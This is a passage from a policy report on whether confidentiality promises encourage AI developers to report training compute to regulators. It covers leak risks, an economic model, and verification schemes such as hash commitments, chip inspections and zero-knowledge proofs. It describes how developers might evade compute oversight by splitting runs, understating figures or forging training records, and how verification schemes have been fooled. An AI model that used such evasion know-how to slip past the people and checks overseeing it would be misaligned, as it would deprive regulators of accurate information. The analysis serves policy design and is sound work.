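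A promise of confidentiality therefore discourages officials from leaking and also strengthens the developer's claim to compensation if the government later publishes the information. The claim would be much weaker if the law had said from the start that compute reports would be published.

The government could not easily argue that a developer had accepted the terms of a compulsory BIS survey, because the developer would get no license or other benefit in return. New York and Illinois might have a better argument, since a large developer cannot lawfully work on a frontier model there without filing a statement. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), however, the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit for which the government could demand property. It distinguished Monsanto's case because pesticides are dangerous. A court would have to decide whether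 a frontier model is an ordinary product, like raisins, or a dangerous one, like pesticides.

Tobacco companies used the same argument successfully against a Massachusetts law that required them to list each brand's ingredients and allowed the state to publish the lists on public health grounds. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), a federal appeals court found the law an unconstitutional taking. The case suggests that courts can be sympathetic to companies when a state demands a secret recipe and reserves the right to publish it.

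xAI has made a similar claim against AB 2013, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post information on their websites about the data used to train their systems. This includes where the datasets came from, how many data points they contain, and whether the developer bought or licensed them. It has no general exemption for trade secrets. xAI sued shortly before the law took effect, arguing that it took the company's property and forced it to speak.

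In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it would have to reveal any trade secrets. No court appears to have issued a final ruling on the property claim since.

xAI's argument would be weaker against a confidential compute report, even though compute is a better-defined secret than a company's general approach to data. AB 2013 concerns public summaries of datasets, which competitors can read. An agency that keeps a compute report to itself leaves the secret's commercial value almost intact. Monsanto's successful claim concerned data that the agency would publish or use to help a rival, and the Court did not suggest that the agency had taken anything merely by receiving the data. Under SB 53, a developer can redact its trade secrets, so it would struggle to show that California had taken them.

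The constitutional claim would also do little to help a developer avoid reporting. Courts do not usually block a law as a taking if the owner can seek compensation afterwards, so the developer would have to file its report, wait for the government to disclose it, and then prove what the secret had been worth. The value would be especially hard to prove for the compute of a planned run, because the developer would have to show how much of its lead it lost because a rival had advance notice.

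AB 2013 could also make a leaked compute report more useful to rivals. A competitor that knows a run's compute and the amount of training data can use the formula C = 6ND to estimate the number of parameters without relying on the Chinchilla ratio. The estimate would still be rough, because the law allows developers to give the number of data points in general ranges, and data points are not the same as tokens.

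## How information held by government reaches competitors

The penalty in section 705(d) applies to people who willfully disclose a firm's information, but hackers were responsible for the best-documented recent security failures at federal agencies. A compute report could also reach a competitor through an official with a stake in a rival, a mistake, or a lawful decision to share it. Rivals already learn a good deal about each other without the government, so a developer should worry only about the risk that a report adds.

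### Hackers

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. They gained access to the official and personal mailboxes of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), they had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only on consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open essentially any account on Microsoft's email service for organizations.

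The hackers could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. State discovered the intrusion because it had paid Microsoft for a more detailed access log and written its own alert for suspicious entries. Few if any of the other victims had bought that log. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors by Microsoft, which still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

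The hackers cannot have found answers to the AI survey in those mailboxes, because no developer had yet answered it. But they also breached email accounts at BIS, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025). In September 2024, just over a year after the hack, BIS proposed that developers email their quarterly notices to an ordinary BIS address, and SIIA opposed this.

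The inbox might not have held the most sensitive figures. According to the Federal Register, BIS would have set the form of the detailed answers only after receiving a notice, so developers might have sent their exact compute and dates through a safer system. A hacker who read only the first notices would have learned which companies planned a large run or cluster.

A safer system for the answers would still have depended on BIS's own networks. Between May 2024 and April 2025, the inspector general's staff tested three of those networks, assuming that an attacker or a disloyal employee was already inside. They removed more than 100,000 made-up records, including Social Security and passport numbers, by email and other means. BIS discovered the theft four days later, when it reviewed the incident. BIS detected nothing on one network, and on the other two it did not notice the testers for about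 nine days, until they deliberately set off an alarm.

The testers guessed the passwords of 847 of 6,638 accounts, 814 of which still had the default password from the BIS helpdesk. When security staff locked the testers out, the testers phoned the helpdesk, which gave them an administrator password without checking who they were.

The inspector general did not name the three networks, so it is unclear whether BIS kept any AI survey answers on them. BIS accepted all 13 recommendations, including one to adopt a tool for stopping sensitive data from leaving its networks. Such a tool should help against bulk theft of personal records but would be less likely to detect a single compute figure in the text of an email.

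The cybersecurity agency CISA, whose software portal SIIA had recommended as a model, was also breached. On January 19, 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's remote-access software. Between January 23 and 26, an intruder used flaws in that software to attack CISA's own Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Chemical companies had used the tool to report which dangerous chemicals they held, in what quantities, and how they protected them.

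CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* tells these companies that investigators found no evidence that anyone had taken data, and that CISA had encrypted all of it. But in a notice to Congress, which Senator Chuck Grassley attached to a letter to CISA (Grassley (2025)), the Department of Homeland Security said the system was so antiquated that CISA "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". The department had not identified the intruder by April 2024.

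This kind of uncertainty would harm an AI developer. If BIS warned it that a hacker might have seen the date of its next training run, the developer would have to decide whether to change its plans without knowing whether any rival had the date. The warning might also come too late to be useful. CISA held its first webinar for the affected companies on June 24, five months after the intrusion.

The chemical tool also held data that the government no longer had the power to collect. Congress had let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the breach, but the companies' reports were still in the system. If BIS still has the answers to its 2024 survey, a hacker could find them in the same way.

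The most recent breach of an agency that holds confidential business reports was in November 2026, when the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions, disclosed that an intruder had reached a limited subset of its systems. FinCEN did not say whether the intruder had taken any data, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. Hackers had also breached an Air Force cloud system, an unclassified CIA system and an FBI law enforcement database, according to the Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026).

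Section 705(d) would have made no difference to any of these intrusions. Hacking a government computer is already a serious crime, but prosecutors can rarely arrest people who work for a foreign state. None of the accounts describes a company's secrets reaching a competitor, though that would be hard to detect.

Which competitors might benefit from a hack depends on who the hacker is. Chinese intelligence officers might give a stolen compute figure to a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, but they have no obvious reason to help Anthropic against OpenAI. A criminal group might publish stolen reports online if a ransom went unpaid, and then every rival could read them.

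### Officials with interests in a rival

American developers have more reason to worry about an official who has ties to one of their rivals. President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on January 20, 2025, to cut costs and modernize federal technology. Elon Musk played a central role in it while also running SpaceX and xAI. DOGE staff sought access to databases across the government, some of which held information about competitors of Musk's companies.

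The best evidence about access comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. In April 2026, GAO found that the Treasury had not fully followed its security rules when it gave a DOGE employee access to three payment systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Worker Got Treasury Payment Data Without Security Checks* (2026). The policy site Legis1 notes that GAO did not allege any misuse of the data. Government Executive (2026) reported that a federal judge restricted DOGE's access to sensitive Treasury systems in 2025 but later allowed some of it.

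The evidence is more contested for the National Labor Relations Board, which has handled complaints against SpaceX. A member of the board's IT staff told Congress in April 2025 that DOGE staff had unlawfully accessed its case files and allowed data to leave the agency. GAO checked the sign-in logs for accounts assigned to DOGE staff and found no sign-ins during the periods it examined. This weakens the allegation but does not settle it, because the whistleblower had described secretive methods and the logs would not show someone using a different account. The board's inspector general was still investigating in April 2026.

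The Washington Post's *DOGE Has the Keys to Sensitive Data That Could Help Elon Musk* reported no evidence that DOGE had viewed or misused government information to benefit Musk's businesses. An executive at a SpaceX competitor told the newspaper that companies assume the data they submit is protected and that "now, it feels that we are vulnerable". The company had discussed the problem in high-level meetings but kept quiet in public for fear of losing government contracts. Competitors' public silence is therefore weak evidence that they were unconcerned.

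It is also hard to establish which officials had a conflict of interest. GAO identified 206 people who held DOGE positions in the Executive Office of the President up to January 2026, according to MeriTalk. Twenty-seven were special government employees, temporary officials who may have substantial outside financial interests. The Executive Office did not respond when GAO asked for their financial disclosures. DOGE's temporary organization ended on July 4, 2026, but GAO notes that staff at other agencies could continue some of its work.

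No public account shows DOGE staff reading the answers to the 2024 AI survey. If a future official with a stake in xAI asked to see OpenAI's compute report, the law would do little to prevent it. Section 705(d) would hardly apply to an official whom the agency had authorized to read the file. Another law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part personally and substantially in an official matter that affects their own finances, but reading a report might not count. Many of the lawsuits against DOGE relied on the Privacy Act, which protects records about individuals and would not cover a company's compute report.

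An official who used a firm's reported compute figure to help a rival would violate federal ethics rules, which forbid employees to use nonpublic information for private gain, and could also be committing trade secret theft. But violating the ethics rules mostly leads to discipline or dismissal, which would do little to deter a temporary official with a company to return to. Prosecutors would also have to show that the rival acted on the figure rather than making a lucky decision.

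BIS could reduce this risk by letting only a few named officials open each report and recording when they do. It lacked such controls over its most comparable records, those on export licenses. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS's export licensing software could not limit users to their own cases, so a single account could read every company's sensitive trade data.

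### Mistakes, job changes and authorized sharing

An official who leaves BIS may lawfully join an AI developer, even one that BIS surveyed, because federal law mainly restricts former officials from lobbying their old agency. Section 705(d) still forbids them to disclose what they learned, but the Trade Secrets Act may not apply to them after they leave.

Officials often move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, a senior White House official for technology, both joined Anthropic in 2025. Nothing suggests that either took a rival's secrets or had seen the survey answers. But a former official could help a new employer without disclosing anything. Someone who knew that a rival had planned a training run ten times larger than its last one might advise against delaying a launch. It would be very hard to prove that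 the advice relied on confidential information, and section 705(d) does not forbid giving it.

Officials also talk to reporters. Four former Commerce officials who feared reprisals still spoke anonymously about the department's failure to act on alleged chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. They were complaining about the department's decisions, and a company's compute figure would rarely support that kind of complaint. It might if officials thought the government was ignoring a dangerous training run. Section 705(d) forbids such a leak and probably deters most officials, though it is less likely to deter those who believe they are preventing a disaster.

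The law does little to prevent honest mistakes, because section 705(d) punishes only willful disclosure. BIS knew that readers can sometimes recover text blacked out on a computer, so it advised anyone commenting on its proposed rule to print the public version of their comment and scan the paper.

Confidential information can also leak through court documents. In June 2023, when the Federal Trade Commission was trying to stop Microsoft from buying the game publisher Activision, a court document included confidential Sony figures blacked out with a marker pen. Readers could still make out that one of Sony's games had cost about $220 million. That September, Microsoft's plans for unreleased Xbox consoles appeared on the court's website after someone uploaded the wrong files. A compute report would contain the same kind of information as Sony's costs and Microsoft's release dates.

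If a court ordered BIS to produce a report in a lawsuit, the judge could restrict who sees it and punish anyone who broke the restrictions. A figure from the report may still become public if it matters to the trial. In 2025, for example, the government's antitrust case against Google revealed that the company's Gemini chatbot had about 350 million monthly users.

If the President made the necessary finding about national defense, BIS could share a report with an allied government. The report's confidentiality would then depend on the ally's laws and any agreement between the two countries, since US prosecutors would find it hard to charge a foreign official who leaked it. Allies also have their own developers to support. For example, Bpifrance, a French state investment bank, has invested in Mistral, which competes with American developers.

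If a President revealed a figure without making that finding, the penalty would be a weak deterrent, because the Supreme Court held in Trump v. United States (2024) that former presidents are at least presumptively immune from prosecution for official acts. Presidential disclosure is probably the least likely way for a figure to reach competitors, because a President who wanted to pressure an AI developer would have more effective means.

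### How rivals already learn about each other

Leading AI developers often hire one another's researchers. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left for Thinking Machines Lab about six months later. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. These researchers' contracts forbid them to share their old employer's secrets, but they still know how large its last training run was and which experiments worked.

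Some departures lead to lawsuits or prosecutions. In August 2025, xAI accused a former engineer of copying confidential files before he took a job at OpenAI, and it sued OpenAI a month later. A judge dismissed the first version of the case against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI had done anything wrong. In January 2026, a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of stealing files about the hardware and software of Google's AI data centers while he was building a company in China. Those files would have been far more useful to a competitor than a figure for total compute.

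A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer can also see how many are running and for how long, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of training compute. Google supplies chips to Anthropic, owns part of it, and competes with it. Microsoft has hosted much of OpenAI's training and builds its own models. Their contracts presumably forbid data center staff from sharing customers' figures with the staff who train models, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies comply.

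In a speech in March 2024, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, described training a GPT model with 1.8 trillion parameters in three to five months on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Many listeners assumed that he meant GPT-4. Each A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so if the chips averaged a third of that speed, the run would have used between 2 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 operations. If Huang was describing GPT-4, a supplier told the public more about the model's training than OpenAI had in its technical report.

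Investors are another source, as OpenAI's leaked memo about Anthropic's computing capacity showed. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said under oath in 2025 that OpenAI had warned investors with access to its confidential information that they would lose that access if they made more than passive investments in its competitors.

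Developers' own systems are not always safer than the government's. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, and the press reported the breach in July 2024.

Not every competitor can learn everything from these sources. Epoch AI has had difficulty estimating the compute of 2026 models, which suggests that recent figures seldom become public, but a rival that has just hired one of the engineers involved may know more than Epoch AI. Rivals are less likely to know about a future run, because fewer people know the plan and it may change before any of them leaves.

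### How much risk a report adds

A rival might learn a figure from the government's copy, with probability p, or from other sources, with probability q. If the two are independent, reporting the figure raises the rival's chance of knowing it by p × (1 − q). A developer whose rivals would almost certainly learn the figure anyway therefore has little to lose from reporting it, however careless the government is.

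Suppose that a foreign state's hackers have a one-in-ten chance of reading a compute report while it is still useful, and that the state would then have a one-in-five chance of passing the figure to one of its own developers in time. Then p, the chance that the report's figure reaches the developer, is 2%. If the developer already had a 60% chance of learning the compute of a finished run from other sources, the report raises that chance by 0.8 percentage points. If it had only a 20% chance of learning the compute of a planned run, the report raises that chance by 1.6 points.

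These numbers are guesses, and the first is the least certain. If hackers were already in BIS's network undetected, as the inspector general's testers were for nine days, they would almost certainly read the report. Then p would be about 20%, and the report would add 16 points for a planned run.

American rivals are probably much less likely than foreign ones to get a company's report through the government, because they would need a dishonest insider, a mistake or a public leak. They are also more likely to learn the same information in other ways, since they hire from the same laboratories and rent from the same cloud providers. A report to BIS would therefore add little to the risk that Anthropic learns OpenAI's plans, unless an official had a stake in one of the companies. Developers abroad have fewer of these connections, and a single break-in could give them the plans of up to 15 companies,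 whereas an engineer who changes jobs usually knows the plans of only one.

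## How a confidentiality guarantee changes the decision to report

A developer that must report its compute can compare the cost of filing with the cost of hiding. In the simplest version, it files if

B + R + pL < qF + S

The left side adds up the costs of reporting. B is the paperwork burden, R is regulatory exposure, p is the added chance of a leak from reporting, and L is the loss if a leak happens. The right side adds up the costs of hiding. The firm has a chance q of getting caught and would then lose F, which includes fines and damage to its reputation. S is the cost of concealment, such as training less efficiently so that no single site looks too large. A promise of confidentiality changes only p.

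Economists have little established theory about how a confidentiality guarantee changes the decision to report. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that they have carefully worked out the economics of patents and copyright but have no equally robust account of trade secrets and confidentiality.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented, except B, which follows from BIS's estimate of the hours. Suppose that B is $0.07 million, R is $5 million, L is $200 million, and hiding costs the firm $10 million (qF + S). Without a promise of confidentiality, the firm puts the chance of a leak at 5%, so pL is $10 million, reporting costs $15.07 million, and the firm hides. A promise that cuts the chance to 1% reduces pL to $2 million and the cost of reporting to $7.07 million, so the firm reports.

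Now suppose R is $20 million. The same promise reduces the cost of reporting from $30.07 million to $22.07 million, but the firm still hides. Even if the government never leaked anything, reporting would cost $20.07 million, twice the cost of hiding.

| Firm | R | L | Cost of reporting at p = 5% | Cost of reporting at p = 1% | Decision if hiding costs $10m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about leaks | $5m | $200m | $15.07m | $7.07m | Reports only with the promise |
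| Worried about regulation | $20m | $200m | $30.07m | $22.07m | Hides either way |
| Little to lose from a leak | $5m | $50m | $7.57m | $5.57m | Reports either way |
| Enormous leak loss | $5m | $1,000m | $55.07m | $15.07m | Hides either way |

A confidentiality promise changes a firm's decision only if fear of a leak is what keeps it from reporting, and only if the promise makes a leak unlikely enough. The firm in the last row hides despite the promise, because a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is still an expected loss of $10 million. The firm in the first row reports once p falls below about 2.5%.

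A legal promise may cut p by less than the example assumes, because it deters officials but not hackers. If hackers account for four of the five percentage points, a promise that stopped every official from leaking would cut p only to 4%. Reporting would still cost $13.07 million and the firm would still hide, so the government would do better to secure its computers.

The loss from a leak, L, also depends on what else a competitor knows. Google told Wan and colleagues that it does not publish operation counts because, together with parameters, they "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when it must also describe the model's architecture and training data. L may therefore be larger in Europe, where regulators can ask for all of these, than it would have been under a BIS survey that asked only for compute. Google did not estimate the loss, and its explanation was only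 about publishing the counts.

R should include only the regulation that the firm's own report makes more likely. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) has a similar model in which banks report suspected money laundering. Audits, subpoenas and defaults trigger investigations whatever any one bank reports, so a bank that shades its report barely changes its own compliance costs. Firms have less incentive to report compute honestly, because so few of them report that one alarming report could easily prompt a new rule.

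The banks in that model also receive a reward for accurate reports, and they report truthfully if the reward exceeds their compliance and leakage costs. A government could also reward AI developers for accurate reports, for example with access to public computing resources. With a promise of confidentiality, the firm worried about regulation would need a reward of just over $12 million.

### Leaders, shared breaches and promises that may not last

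The firms with the largest leads have the most to lose from a leak. If a leak would cost the leader $200 million and a laggard $50 million, the laggard might report without a promise of confidentiality when the leader wouldn't. A regulator that relied on voluntary reports would then hear mostly from the firms whose models mattered least. But laggards also have secrets, such as how much compute they used on a mediocre model.

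One breach could also expose every firm at once. If 15 firms each faced an independent 5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 54%. If all the reports were stored on one network, there might instead be a 5% chance that all 15 leaked together, at a total loss of $3 billion. Each firm's p is 5% in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer. But after a shared breach, every firm would raise its estimate of p at the same time, and the regulator could lose the whole industry's cooperation.

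Firms will also discount a promise that a later government can undo. Suppose the firm in the first row of the table sees an 80% chance that the promise will hold for as long as the figure is sensitive. Its estimate of p is then 1.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%), and reporting costs $8.67 million, so it still files. It would hide if it thought the promise had less than about a 63% chance of holding.

How long a confidentiality promise lasts matters more for regulation than for leaks. A firm needs to keep its plan for a training run secret for perhaps a year, and most promises last that long. But a report can expose the firm to regulation for as long as the government keeps it. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and a future administration could just as quickly decide to use old reports to justify new rules.

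The formula also treats a 5% chance of losing $200 million as no worse than a certain payment of $10 million. A small developer that could not survive the loss would give that risk more weight than the formula does.

### Effects on the four ways of hiding compute

A promise of confidentiality should not change whether a firm publishes its compute. Publishing tells every rival, so p is effectively 100% and the firm in the example would lose the full $200 million. Firms that reported fully under a good promise would probably still publish nothing.

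Keeping a run below the threshold is lawful, so qF is zero and the only cost is S, here the value of the training the firm gives up. A firm that wanted 1.1 × 10^26 operations and stops at 9 × 10^25 gives up 18% of its compute. If that costs it $3 million, it will stay below the threshold even with the promise, because reporting would cost $7.07 million. A firm that wanted 10^27 operations would have to give up more than nine-tenths of them and would almost certainly report with or without the promise. The promise can change the decision only for runs somewhat above the threshold.

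Whether a firm would split a run to avoid reporting depends largely on how clear the rule is. Under BIS's proposal, a run across two data centers still counted as one run, so a firm that split it and stayed silent would have broken the law and trained more slowly. Splitting might still appeal to the firm if two small sites attracted less attention and so lowered q. A firm that counted pre-training and fine-tuning separately would have had a reasonable argument for doing so, which makes F small. If qF + S fell from $10 million to $4 million as a result, the firm would not report even with a promise of confidentiality. An explicit instruction to add the stages together, like the one in California's law, would do more to get that firm to report than any confidentiality clause.

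Omitting or falsifying a report carries the largest F, since the people responsible risk prison. A firm that fears leaks can have a reason to falsify its report as well as to omit it, because a false figure would mislead any rival that stole it. A believable promise of confidentiality removes that reason. It doesn't remove the temptation to understate a run's compute to avoid regulation, and *An Economy of AI Agents* compares AI firms with banks that game their stress tests.

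A government could also raise F. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes letting only developers that submit to oversight gather enough compute for a frontier training run. A firm caught hiding a run could then lose the ability to train its next one, which would cost it far more than the fine in the DPA.

Tougher penalties can reduce disclosure to a market. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, studies a seller who owes buyers damages if he is caught withholding his estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught rise, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. A fine paid to the government compensates nobody, so the same effect is unlikely with compute reports.

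### Why firms do not simply publish their compute

Economists have argued since Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that firms can be expected to reveal everything even if no law requires it. Suppose that five firms are worth $20 million, $40 million, $60 million, $80 million and $100 million. Each can prove its value at no cost, but investors cannot otherwise tell them apart, so they value each at the average, $60 million. The two best firms gain by proving their value. The average of the rest then falls to $40 million, so the $60 million firm proves its value too. That leaves an average of $30 million, so the $40 million firm does the same. Only the worst firm stays silent, and investors can infer its value from that.

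This argument does not seem to apply to compute, since developers have mostly kept their figures private. If it did, those that trained efficiently would publish their figures next to their benchmark scores, and investors would assume that the others had wasted their money.

In 1983 the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia showed that a cost of disclosure, such as the cost of informing rivals, stops this process partway. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly between zero and $100 million and disclosure costs $10 million. A firm worth $20 million is left with $10 million if it discloses. If it stays silent along with every firm worth less, investors value it at the average of the silent group, which is also $10 million. Only firms worth more than $20 million therefore disclose. If disclosure cost $30 million, the dividing line would rise to $60 million, and at $50 million or more nobody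 would disclose. Investors cannot conclude much from a firm's silence when the firm may simply have something to protect.

Verrecchia assumed that disclosure costs every firm the same amount. With compute, the cost is probably highest for the firm with the best news, because rivals learn most from an unusually efficient training run. The most efficient developer may therefore stay silent, whereas in Verrecchia's model the firms with the best news disclose.

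### Why telling a regulator is different

A large compute figure is usually bad news to a regulator, so firms with small runs have the strongest reason to report. They can escape attention by proving that they are below the threshold. If a regulator asked every large developer for its compute, it could reasonably treat a refusal as a sign that the firm was above the threshold. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, takes this view of developers that refuse to cooperate with checks on their training, and compares them with firms that refuse a financial audit.

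If a regulator keeps reports confidential, a firm can also inform the regulator without informing the market. Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argues that bank supervisors would find it harder to collect information if they had to publish it, presumably because they would have to search for facts that banks now volunteer. Prescott also defends the rules that forbid banks to release their own examination results. One possible reason for such rules comes from Grossman's and Milgrom's argument. If banks could publish their results, the strong ones would, investors would grow suspicious of the others, and soon no examination would be private. AI developers can presumably publish their own compute reports, so they could face the same pressure from investors.

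Secrecy alone may not be enough to make firms honest. In the model in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (2015), banks tell regulators the truth only if regulators show forbearance, sometimes holding back from action that the facts would justify. For an AI developer, forbearance would lower R, which confidentiality cannot do. The regulator's actions can also reveal the contents of a report. If BIS publicly ordered one developer to delay a training run, competitors would learn that the run existed, even without a leak.

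That model also implies that regulators should disclose their results when their own risk model is relatively inaccurate. Compute is a crude measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so the exception might apply to compute reports. But investors can use bank data to judge which banks are safe, whereas few outsiders could judge an AI model's safety from its compute.

### Bands, delays and outside holders

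A government can reduce pL by cutting L as well as p. If a less revealing report lowered the leak loss from $200 million to $40 million, pL at 5% would fall to $2 million, the same as if a promise had cut p to 1%. Because the government never collects the omitted details, hackers can't steal them from it and a later government can't publish them.

The regulator learns less in return, but it can check very little now. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud providers' billing records are the best current check, but they miss chips that a developer owns and do not combine usage across providers.

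A firm could report compute in bands, saying for example that a run used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. A rival applying the Chinchilla rule to that range would estimate anywhere from 0.9 trillion to 2.9 trillion parameters, which is hardly better than an outside guess. The regulator could no longer rank runs within a band or follow trends closely, because a tenfold band covers about 17 months of progress if compute grows fivefold a year. It could check the firm's arithmetic only if inspectors could see the exact calculation on the firm's premises. Bands lower L but not R, and BIS or the AI Office could adopt them just by changing a form.

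A firm could report the exact figure and dates some months after it releases the model. In lecture slides on Verrecchia's paper, Christina Zhu suggests that the harm from informing rivals may shrink over time, so a firm that stays silent today may disclose later. She connects this with companies' delays in reporting their accounts. Delay protects the plan for a run, which is the part rivals could use most. But the regulator loses the chance to ask questions before or during the run, and must later rely on old logs and on staff who may have left. Delay needs only a new deadline, but it would defeat the purpose of the proposed BIS rule, under which firms would give six months' notice, and of the EU's two-week deadline.

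An outside holder, such as an audit firm, could keep the exact figure and tell the regulator only whether the run crossed a threshold. It would release the record under agreed conditions, for example after a serious incident. Until then, the regulator could not check the figure or the method behind it and would have to rely on the holder's competence. Section 705(d) probably would not protect the record.

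If one holder kept every developer's records, a single breach could expose them all. Each developer could avoid this by giving one holder a random number and another holder its compute figure minus that number, so that neither could work out the figure alone. Audit firms could start holding these records soon, but a law would have to give the regulator the right to open them.

### Commitments and proofs about training

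A firm can also commit to a figure now and reveal it later. It runs its record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, and sends the regulator only the code. Nobody can practically recover the file from the code or find a second file that produces the same code. When the firm later hands over the record, the regulator runs the same function on it, and a matching code proves that the firm has not altered the record since it sent the code.

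A compute figure is easy to guess from its hash because it is a single number. If firms report three significant figures, there are only 900 possible values between 10^26 and 10^27, and a rival that stole the hash could hash all of them almost instantly to find the match. The firm therefore has to add a long random string to the record before hashing it.

A firm could file a compute range and a hash of the exact record when a run starts, then reveal the record six months after release. The regulator would hear about the run in time to ask questions, and anyone who stole the filing at that point would learn only the range. Until the firm revealed the record, the regulator could confirm only that it existed when the firm filed the hash. Afterwards, the regulator could confirm that the record was unchanged, but not that it was accurate, since a firm can commit to a false figure. The method is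 otherwise ready to use because hash functions are standard software.

Shavit proposed a way to test whether the record is true. The firm keeps a transcript of the training run, which includes its settings, the order of its data and copies of the model saved along the way. It files only hashes of this transcript. Software built into the chips also saves a hash of part of the model at random moments. Inspectors later pick chips at random, and the firm must produce the transcript that explains what they find inside a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster repeats short stretches of the training and checks that the results roughly match. The regulator learns whether the firm told the truth and followed the rules, without reading the transcript.

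Shavit calculated that for a firm with 100,000 chips and a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, only about 60 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days. That probability holds only if the run continues to at least twice the limit, and it depends on an accurate register of who owns which chips.

Shavit's method is not ready, mainly because nobody has found a secure way to test the transcripts. Researchers have fooled earlier versions of the test with fake records. A firm might also split one long run into several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random numbers that the regulator can reproduce, but that would be awkward for developers, who often continue training an existing model. He also suggested that firms commit to their data before training starts, but saw no obvious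 way to do this for some kinds of reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist yet. This problem has grown since 2023 as developers have used more reinforcement learning.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have since greatly reduced the overhead of record-keeping. Their software adds a signed entry to a chain at every training step, with short fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the step. It then repeats a random sample of steps to confirm they happened as recorded. On a model with about 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The method certifies data rather than compute, but a regulator that knew the number of operations in each step could multiply it by the number of steps to calculate a run's total compute. The regulator still could not detect runs that the firm never recorded.

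The tests covered models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, while a run of 10^26 operations might produce a model several hundred times larger. Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot forge or copy the deliberately scrambled software that signs the entries, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is a leading AI developer.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for that trust. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a firm could in principle prove that a run took less than 10^26 operations without giving the number. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a 30-day run would take about 82 years to prove on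 the same hardware. The ratio would probably be worse for pre-training, because it changes the whole model, while this fine-tuning method leaves most of it unchanged. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, also rates training as much harder to prove than running a finished model.

Proofs that need less computation leave out the training process, so they cannot measure training compute. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the firm commits to a finished model, and the auditor then chooses test questions. The firm proves that the model's score falls within an agreed band, without revealing the model. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main calculations take 131 seconds to prove. The proving time does not depend on how long the firm trained the model, so the proof would look the same whether training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. A regulator could use this kind of proof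 only by replacing its compute threshold with a test of what models can do.

Chips could also certify their own work much faster than a mathematical proof would, but *OVIG* (2026) calls these hardware guarantees incomplete because attackers can still exploit weaknesses in the chips or their host computers. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but it uses debugging features that Ansari considers weak protection against a dishonest owner. Secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, by one estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough.

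None of these methods detects a run that a firm leaves out of its reports. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices on every cable in and out of a data center that hash all the traffic. The inspector receives only the hashes and can later demand that a secure facility check the data behind any of them. Randomly checking 3,200 records would give a 96% chance of catching a firm that had misreported 0.1% of all its records. The devices would not stop a secret run, but they would make it hard to move the finished model out of the data center. They are only a design so far, and they would work only if someone also guarded the building.

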